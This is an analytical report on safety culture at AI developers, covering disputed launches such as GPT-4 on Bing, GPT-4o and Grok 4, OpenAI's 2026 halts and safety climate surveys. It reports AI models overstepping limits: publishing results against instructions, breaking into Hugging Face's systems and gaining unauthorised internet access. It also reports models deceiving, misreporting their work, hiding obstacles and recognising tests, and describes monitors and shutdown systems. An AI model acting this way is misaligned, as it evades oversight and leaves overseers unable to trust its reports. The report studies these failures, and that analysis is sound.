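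In a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested the model in India without the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board approved it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this disputed claim was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

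The New Yorker returned to the episode in an investigation published in April 2026. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, which settles which model it used. Madhyamam also repeats the magazine's claim, based on the magazine's sources, that Microsoft went ahead without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021.

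Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, learned of the Indian trial informally and by accident, after a meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board that winter that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but his fellow director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Toner found this out by asking for the paperwork. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the Indian trial was one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

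Toner and McCauley both voted to dismiss Altman, so they have an interest in how people see the episode. But McCauley testified under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that there had been growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight of the company, Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether its launches were safe.

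Competition explains part of what happened. techyes, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Microsoft executives were anxious about ChatGPT, which OpenAI told them about only a few weeks before its release. But Microsoft's trial had begun before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot's success can't explain the decision to start it. Microsoft's staff may also have thought differently about testing. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Search engine companies constantly test features on a small share of users without asking a safety board for permission.

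The two companies therefore seem not to have agreed on who could stop the trial, because they had not agreed that a trial needed permission. Microsoft has since published its own framework for frontier models, which makes executives in charge of AI governance responsible for deployment decisions. OpenAI now requires a safety review before its own staff use a new model, so it would be harder to argue today that a trial with customers does not need one.

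### GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after Altman's return. ETV Bharat reported that this version already let the board reverse the leaders' decisions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) presented this as a sign that directors were gaining power.

GPT-4o was an early trial of the new rules. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July The Washington Post reported that the safety team had about a week to run the new tests for catastrophic risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people told the newspaper that staff felt pressed to meet the leadership's launch date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited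 employees to the launch party before the tests began.

A spokeswoman for OpenAI said the company "didn't cut corners", though it recognised the launch had been stressful. An anonymous member of the preparedness team said the team had completed all the tests on a compressed schedule. This person added that OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", as Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* also reports.

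The single week of testing covered only the tests that the new framework required. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before the launch. OpenAI also held back the model's voice feature, partly because safety tests were unfinished, so it was evidently able to delay part of a release.

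Both sides agree that OpenAI finished the tests and that there was very little time, but they disagree about whether that was good enough. The company's spokeswoman pointed to the testers' work, while the employee who spoke of failure seems to have expected the tests to have a real chance of changing the launch. The two sides had not agreed on what would happen if the results were still unclear on the launch date.

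In August OpenAI published a safety report that rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium", which was low enough for release under the framework. The launch may therefore have been the right decision, but we cannot tell from this what OpenAI's leaders would have done if they had received a worrying result three days before the event. Inexperience is a plausible alternative explanation for the rush, since a small team was running a new procedure, and so is competition, given the date of Google's conference.

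OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee two weeks after the launch. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended changes to governance and safety practices, which OpenAI adopted. But testing time did not obviously increase. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that some testers had less than a week with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule partly to automated tests. Automation may well make testing much faster, but it doesn't give people more time to argue about a strange result.

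### Grok 4 in July 2025

Musk's company xAI launched its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. The previous day, the company's chatbot had praised Hitler in posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had made the chatbot imitate users' extremist posts. Shortly after the launch, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it ought to match its maker's views, and the company changed the model's instructions.

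Most of the prominent critics of xAI's decision to release Grok 4 without a safety report worked for rivals. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless, but conceded that other developers' reporting had faults too. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, so outsiders could not judge them.

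xAI's only written safety process was unfinished when it launched Grok 4. In February 2025 the company had published a draft safety framework that applied to future models, and had promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and released the final version on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, together with a safety report on Grok 4. According to the report, the model outperformed human experts on some tests of biological knowledge, and xAI had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons.

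Little is known about what xAI's staff thought before the launch, so it is hard to say which shared answer the company lacked. They may all have agreed that the tests were sufficient and that a report could wait. The industry had not settled whether a safety report must come before a release. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March about three weeks before publishing its safety report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no separate report. xAI, a young company racing to catch up, may simply have had too few people to finish a report.

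xAI has published safety reports with later models, and California law now obliges large developers to publish one by the time they release a new frontier model. Grok's behaviour has remained a problem. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes its propensity to post racist messages and to create sexual images of adults without their consent and of children. During the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former employee whose testimony was critical of the company, to say that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than xAI's.

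### Signs that colleagues lack a shared answer

Five warning signs recur in these cases, though each also has an innocent explanation. They are usually visible to people inside the company and sometimes to outsiders.

| Sign | Where it appeared | How a company with a good culture could show it |
|---|---|---|
| A launch date fixed before the results | GPT-4o | It needs a date to plan around, and moves it if the tests go badly |
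| Tests that people complete but that cannot change the outcome | GPT-4o, by some employees' account | Earlier tests had already settled the question |
| Teams that name different people as the decider | The Bing trial | Two organisations have only just started to work together |
| Exceptions granted by rank | The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX | Somebody has to be able to overrule a mistaken objection |
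| Rules written afterwards | Grok 4 | Experience revealed a danger that nobody had foreseen |

A fixed release date is weak evidence that a company puts schedule ahead of safety, because nearly every company sets one. Its history of changing release dates because of test results is more useful evidence. OpenAI's record in spring 2024 was mixed, because it planned a party before it had test results for GPT-4o but postponed the voice feature.

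Before testing starts, someone can ask the people who approve the launch to write down which result would make them stop it. They should be able to answer even if the company already has good evidence. If nobody can name such a result, the tests create a record but cannot change the decision.

Disagreement about who decides on a release is more direct evidence that a company lacks a shared safety culture than the other signs are, because such a culture includes an answer to that question. A company could check by asking five people from different teams to write down the decider's name on the same afternoon. Their answers might reasonably differ for a month or two after a merger, but the same disagreement would be hard to excuse a year later.

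Overrides by senior people are suspicious when nobody explains them to the person overruled. FAA employees told the 2024 panel that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with FAA managers that overturned decisions by the agency's oversight staff, without consulting those staff. If a manager hears an engineer out and signs a written reason for disagreeing, the manager may still be wrong, but the engineer knows why she was overruled and can say what evidence would change the decision. Another useful check is whether senior people ever use their rank to delay a launch that everyone below them wants.

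Rules written after the fact are the hardest sign to interpret. The US Navy wrote its SUBSAFE rules after it lost the submarine Thresher, and OpenAI gave testers' misgivings more weight after the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Both were responding to new information. It is more worrying when a company writes a rule to fit what it has already done or, as xAI did, launches without a rule it had already promised.

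How much a sign should change someone's view of a company's culture depends on how much more common it is in bad cultures than in good ones. In an invented example, 90 per cent of companies with a bad culture fix their launch dates in advance, and so do 80 per cent of companies with a good one. Someone who started out evenly divided about a company should become only 53 per cent confident that its culture is bad after learning that it fixes its dates. If 30 per cent of bad companies and 5 per cent of good ones let senior people make unexplained exceptions, seeing one should raise that confidence from 50 to 86 per cent. People often give a vivid detail, such as a premature party invitation, more weight than it deserves.

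### Hindsight and anonymous sources

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. Those who had been told an outcome rated it as more probable than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Hindsight can distort readings of the Boeing engineer's email about the single sensor in the same way. The email now looks like a plain warning, but a large aircraft programme produces thousands of technical questions, and most have satisfactory answers. To judge whether his colleagues should have recognised its importance in 2015, an investigator would have to read it among the other questions they received that month.

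These four launches are also a biased sample, like the three disasters that Barkett and colleagues chose. People rarely write long articles about products that worked well despite a fixed date, a rushed test and a worried engineer.

Much of the evidence from AI companies comes from anonymous sources. They may have good reasons for withholding their names, such as fear of dismissal or a confidentiality agreement, but readers can't tell what they saw for themselves. Repetition also makes such evidence look stronger than it is. Dozens of outlets reported the invitations to GPT-4o's launch party, but The Decoder and Windows Central, for example, both relied on the same Washington Post article, which was based on accounts from a few people.

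A named company spokesman isn't automatically more reliable than a second-hand source. Kokotajlo's claim about India was second-hand, and Microsoft denied part of it on the record. Anyone who sided with Microsoft for that reason would have been wrong about GPT-4 for nearly two years.

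## Releases and training runs that companies stopped in 2026

Outsiders usually hear nothing when a company stops a release, because there is no accident to investigate. OpenAI was unusually open about its halts in 2026, disclosing five between July and September. It withdrew an experimental model from its own staff, restricted work on its next flagship, paused training twice and shelved a planned release. Much of the evidence comes from the company's own posts, in which it says "we" made the decisions without specifying who.

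### The model OpenAI withdrew from its staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. A few months earlier, the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Some OpenAI employees were using it under supervision.

OpenAI suspended access to a model because it behaved in ways that the company's standard tests had not captured. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past the restriction. In one test, it had instructions to share its results only inside the company, and it published them anyway.

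OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that evaluates each session as a whole, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. By 20 July, staff had been using the model again for several weeks.

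The halt therefore probably came before the Hugging Face attack that month. OpenAI cited no threshold that required it to stop, which suggests that people at the company considered odd behaviour enough reason to stop and investigate. But OpenAI gave up little by stopping, since no customer was waiting for the model. It did not say how long the halt lasted, or whether the first person to call for it was an executive or an engineer who had watched the model misbehave.

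### Two reasons to slow down in August

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

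The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a sum. It estimated that its expanded monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers.

On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model. Astra had done so well in early tests that the company "cannot rule out Critical capability level" in cybersecurity, according to a statement quoted in an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Security Affairs' *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* reports that OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of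 its own models over cyber risk.

OpenAI had required safeguards for Critical models during development since April 2025. It applied this rule to Astra before it was sure that the model was Critical. The restriction was therefore based on a sixteen-month-old standard rather than on the July break-in that led to the training pause, in which Astra had played no part. The two decisions are still hard to separate completely, because people who had just dealt with the break-in may have read Astra's scores more cautiously than they would have in June.

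The August post also contained a new rule about alarms. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so they have an obligation to stop, like the workers at Toyota. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas in April 2025 the company had overruled its testers' vague unease about GPT-4o.

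Sam Altman defended the pause by saying OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Shortly before, on 14 August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies could have been right, since they had different models and protections, but OpenAI's staff could see that their main competitor did not think it had to stop.

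### Astra's limited launch

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company also announced that it had restarted its large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

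OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that a limited group of organisations in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme got it first, with wider access planned for the following days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt other customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

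OpenAI supported its claim that the safeguards were adequate with two main comparisons between Astra and its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, while Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July attack and ran it without the protections in customers' versions. Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

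A score of zero does not rule out misbehaviour. If testers had run 100 trials, a model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Astra behaved better in tests, but it was also harder to monitor through its written reasoning, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* pointed out, so that behaviour was harder to check.

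Critics could reasonably call 27 days short for the first model OpenAI had ever rated Critical. The company could answer that it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, and that its framework requires adequate protection, not a fixed wait. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 only days earlier, so the launch date is weak evidence of whether OpenAI acted because its safeguards were ready, in response to Anthropic, or both.

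### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to a later OpenAI post cited in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

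OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If both figures are right, the halt began around the day of the incident, five days before OpenAI disclosed it.

OpenAI responded broadly, stopping similar work as well as the run that had gone wrong. But it took two and a half hours, which is awkward for a company that had announced its 30-minute rule a month earlier. Staff may not have broken the rule, since it covers only the most serious alerts and they may have restricted the model before they ended the run. If the rule did apply, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

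OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's work within 35 seconds of an instruction. This helps if engineers spent most of those hours finding and shutting down processes, but would make little difference if they spent them deciding whether the alert was serious enough to interrupt an expensive run.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks. It was also more deceptive and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It could go beyond what a user had authorised without asking, and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe.

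The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and describing its work, according to Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI and spoke to the Journal. She said there was a trade-off between making an agent persistent and keeping it within its limits. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

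The capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework do not measure whether a model tells the truth about its own work. But after the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, and it blocked this one largely for those reasons. It is not known whether Jain's team had that promise in mind. The decision left OpenAI without the product just before its annual developer conference, although customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old.

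OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, Sol, on 17 November. It tightened the default limits on cyber requests and accepted that this made both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The new Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. Before expanding its own programmers' use of the model, OpenAI examined the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and introduced Control Room.

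The safety report on the new models also recorded problems. Both models more often left out obstacles they had encountered when describing their work, and OpenAI said it was investigating why. In early tests they were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules, so OpenAI adjusted the limits on what they should refuse. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

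These omissions resemble one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. They may be much milder, since leaving out a failed step does less harm than misstating what was done. But OpenAI described the release standard for GPT-6.1 only in general terms. Without comparable figures for both models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met that standard or OpenAI lowered it.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release something. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised prices 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra's and better results than Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the launch came days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had put off its own share sale until 2027.

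### Culture, shock or pressure

A company may halt a release or training run because of a working safety culture, a recent shock or outside pressure, and each cause would produce a different pattern of halts. In a company with a working safety culture, some halts should happen without an accident, and the standards behind them should still apply when the next deadline approaches. If halts are reactions to shocks, they should follow accidents, and the standards should loosen as memories fade. If outside pressure is the cause, halts should follow demands from politicians, investors or the press.

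| What OpenAI halted | Was the standard written beforehand? | Did the halt precede public exposure? | What outlasted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of the long-running model | OpenAI cited none | Probably | New tests, and monitoring of whole sessions |
| Reinforcement learning, for two weeks | OpenAI cited none | No | Wider monitoring and the 30-minute rule |
| Some work on GPT-6 Astra | Yes, since April 2025 | Yes | Limits on who can use its cyber abilities |
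| Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | Partly: the 30-minute rule covered serious alerts, not a general halt | Probably, by a few days | Training without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Only as a general promise from 2025 | Yes | Uncertain, given the faults in GPT-6.2 |

The two training pauses look most like reactions to shocks, since each followed an incident and OpenAI then changed its systems in ways that matched the incident. OpenAI's new rules could still last, as the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme also began with a disaster and has kept its rules for decades, but OpenAI's have been in place for only a few months. In November OpenAI still considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow down its releases.

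Outside pressure only partly explains the halts. The most specific demands came afterwards, when twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October and California's attorney general sued it in November. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed any slowdown, arguing that it would let China get ahead. But there was already less visible pressure before the halts. California's law required OpenAI to follow its own framework, so ignoring the rule on Critical models would have carried a legal risk. Investors might also have objected more to another scandal than to a late product.

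Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argued that when the leading laboratories call for stricter safety, they may be protecting their lead by writing the rules for everyone else. This is a fair worry about common standards, but it does not explain why OpenAI would stop its own work while its competitors carried on.

The best evidence of a working safety culture comes from the three halts that did not follow a public accident. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of these because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. But the news came eight days after the September incident, while training was still paused, so the decision may have been partly a reaction to that incident. The restriction on Astra shows that a written rule could slow valuable work, at least for four weeks. The withdrawal of the long-running model shows that early signs of trouble were taken seriously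 when little money was at stake.

Cautious leaders could have produced all five halts without a shared culture. OpenAI's accounts include no case in which an engineer stopped a run over a manager's objection, or in which someone blocked a launch that executives wanted. Such cases may exist, since a company has little reason to publicize its internal arguments. Without a published example, it is hard to know what would happen under less cautious leaders.

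The July letter in which employees of AI companies called for slower development is evidence of what staff say they believe. Signing it was much easier than holding up a launch, and the signatories worked for several companies, so the letter does not show what most people on any one launch team think. It may still have reduced pluralistic ignorance. An engineer who had assumed that few colleagues shared her doubts now knows that many people in her industry do, though she has learned nothing about whether her manager would back her.

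Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models in 2026, and said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If no incident prompted the delay, it may reflect a working safety culture. But a delay can have many causes, so this one is evidence of such a culture only if Anthropic can show which standard it was waiting to meet.

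### Safety cases before training

Each of OpenAI's halts required someone to decide to interrupt work already under way or planned. On 28 September, the day the Journal reported the end of GPT-6.1 Astra, the company proposed the reverse for training: a frontier reinforcement learning run could not continue without safety documents. If OpenAI enforces the requirement, runs will be on hold by default until someone has made the argument for continuing them, much as the Navy treats a pipe joint as uncertified until someone produces its test record.

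OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of incidents. By November the company described safety cases as a process it had already introduced.

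Such a rule could preserve the lesson of 2026 after the people who remember it have left. It could also become a formality if the team that wants the run writes the safety case and a sympathetic colleague approves it. A rejected safety case would be good evidence that the rule works, particularly if the company kept the run stopped while a competitor moved ahead.

OpenAI has said that its autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made the decision without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In a proposal that InfoCom reported on 1 December, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for common rules requiring developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability.

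They want to define those levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous through better reasoning while its perplexity stayed the same, and its developer would not have to prove anything new unless the other tests caught the change. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

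## How safety culture is measured, and what the measurements show

OpenAI's five halts show what its leaders did, but not what most of its staff would expect the next time a test result was unclear. The usual way to find out is a safety climate survey, in which employees rate their agreement with statements such as "My supervisor would rather miss a deadline than skip a check", typically on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers average each person's answers, then average the results for each team, site or company.

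Researchers prefer survey statements about supervisors and managers, whose conduct a whole team can observe, to statements like "I take safety seriously", which invite people to praise themselves. The survey should also be anonymous and most staff should answer it, because the people who ignore it may be the ones who trust the company least.

### Shared answers and average answers

Suppose two teams of ten people rate the statement "I would be supported if I delayed a launch over a safety concern". In one team, six people answer 3, two answer 2 and two answer 4. In the other, two people answer 1, one answers 2, four answer 3, one answers 4 and two answer 5. Both teams average 3, but only the first team's members hold similar views.

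To tell such teams apart, researchers use an agreement index that Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf proposed in 1984:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answers)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If people chose among the five options at random, the mean would be 3 and the squared distances would be 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. The first team's answers have a variance of 0.4, so its r_wg is 1 − 0.4/2, or 0.8. The second team's variance is 1.8, so its r_wg is 0.1.

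A score of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and a score near 0 means the answers are about as scattered as random ones. The index can also fall below zero. If half a team answers 1 and the other half answers 5, the variance is 4 and r_wg is −1. Some researchers reset negative scores to zero, which hides the difference between a team split into two opposing camps and a team with scattered opinions.

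Researchers often treat 0.7 as enough agreement to speak of a shared climate, but that figure is mostly a convention. The score also depends on the baseline, which is the variance expected from careless answers. Many people who fill in a survey without thinking tick 4 all the way down rather than answering at random. If the baseline variance is 0.9 instead of 2, the first team's score drops from 0.8 to 0.56.

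Even a perfect r_wg shows only that people reach similar answers separately, which is one of the three conditions for a shared culture. It would not reveal pluralistic ignorance, for example.

### Whether the scores predict accidents

Michael Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies of workplace safety in a 2009 meta-analysis. They found a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean that a better climate always went with fewer accidents. If climate and injuries both follow a bell curve, this correlation means that about 63 per cent of groups with a below-average climate have above-average injuries, compared with 37 per cent of groups with an above-average climate.

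The correlation was much weaker, at −0.14, when researchers used individual employees' perceptions instead of a group's. This fits the idea that shared perceptions matter more than individual ones. But averaging a group's answers also cancels out individual moods and misunderstandings, and that alone strengthens a correlation.

Climate correlated more strongly with safe behaviour, at about 0.5. But workers often reported both the climate and their own behaviour in the same questionnaire, so someone who was just happy with their job might have rated both highly.

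In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that an organisation's safety climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, but past injuries predicted climate slightly better, at −0.29. People who have just seen a colleague hurt tend to think less of their employer's attitude to safety, so survey results collected after an accident partly reflect the accident itself. They also found that the prediction was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, and that some surveys had inflated the link by including questions that weren't really about climate.

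Measuring safety climate before injuries occur doesn't prove that the climate caused them. Worn-out machines in a factory may cause more injuries and also lead workers to conclude, correctly, that nobody will pay for new ones. The experiments with supervisors are better evidence of cause, but there are few of them.

The injuries in these studies were also mostly ones that affect a single worker, such as cuts and falls. BP's injury figures were improving before the Texas City explosion. A 2014 study of American nuclear power stations by Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes is more relevant to a company worried about rare disasters. They compared survey responses from 2,876 people at 63 sites, nearly every nuclear site in the country, with measures of plant performance such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. Plants with better survey results tended to perform better on several measures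 in the same period, and there was weaker evidence that they would do so afterwards.

Those relationships were moderate at best. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6 per cent of the differences between plants. The survey covered an average of about 46 people per site, a small part of a nuclear plant's workforce. No plant in the study had a meltdown, so the results concern how smoothly plants ran, which may not indicate how close they were to a disaster.

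### Five refineries with one owner

After the Texas City explosion, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries. More than 7,000 people answered its survey, which focused on preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. The panel also interviewed staff and reviewed company documents.

In its January 2007 report, the Baker Panel concluded that BP had no common safety culture across its US refineries. Cherry Point, in Washington State, had an open and trusting atmosphere, but BP had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Managers also tended to see safety more favourably than the operators and maintenance workers who handled the equipment. A single company average would have hidden these differences between sites and between managers and workers.

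Some of the distrust at Texas City may have resulted from the explosion, as the work of Beus and colleagues suggests. But there had been no comparable disaster at Toledo or Whiting, so the explosion can't explain the whole pattern. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to compare the team that runs the cybersecurity tests, the chatbot's sales team and the executives who approve the launch.

### What AI developers have published

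No AI developer seems to have published a survey of its own safety climate, though some may run them privately. Developers do ask their staff about other things. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers to another internal survey, about how staff use the company's models. Companies could just as easily ask the same staff whether their manager would support someone who held up a launch.

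In a questionnaire published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI gave official answers about which outside organisations tested its o3 model. A company's official answer would be very weak evidence of whether its staff feel able to object.

Outsiders can at least assess what companies write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria taken largely from older industries. One criterion was risk culture, which measured whether a framework described ways to make staff alert to risk in their ordinary work. A framework scored 0 per cent if it didn't mention risk culture, 10 per cent if it barely acknowledged it, 50 per cent for a moderate treatment and 75 per cent for substantial detail.

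Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, for committing to make risk awareness part of the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. It also described safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of danger. xAI and Anthropic each scored 50 per cent, xAI because it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, and Anthropic because it has compulsory information security training.

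These marks are generous for fairly small promises. Security training may teach an engineer to recognise a fraudulent email without teaching her what to do about a strange test result. xAI said only that it might hold a survey, intended as a forecasting exercise. Separately, the researchers gave Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, 90 per cent for how they let staff raise concerns. Anthropic's framework promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. OpenAI got 25 per cent because it had a whistleblowing policy but its framework did not rule out retaliation. The researchers disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

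Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents and do not claim to have measured their culture. They warn that a company may have better habits than it describes, or may not do what it has promised. xAI scored 75 per cent for its commitments to inform the public about risks, although it had launched Grok 4 without a safety report. A company can also raise its score in an afternoon by adding a paragraph about drills, whereas its engineers' expectations of their managers may take years to change. The scores do show that most companies have promised little about safety culture, which limits what anyone could hold them to.

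### Assessors inside the companies

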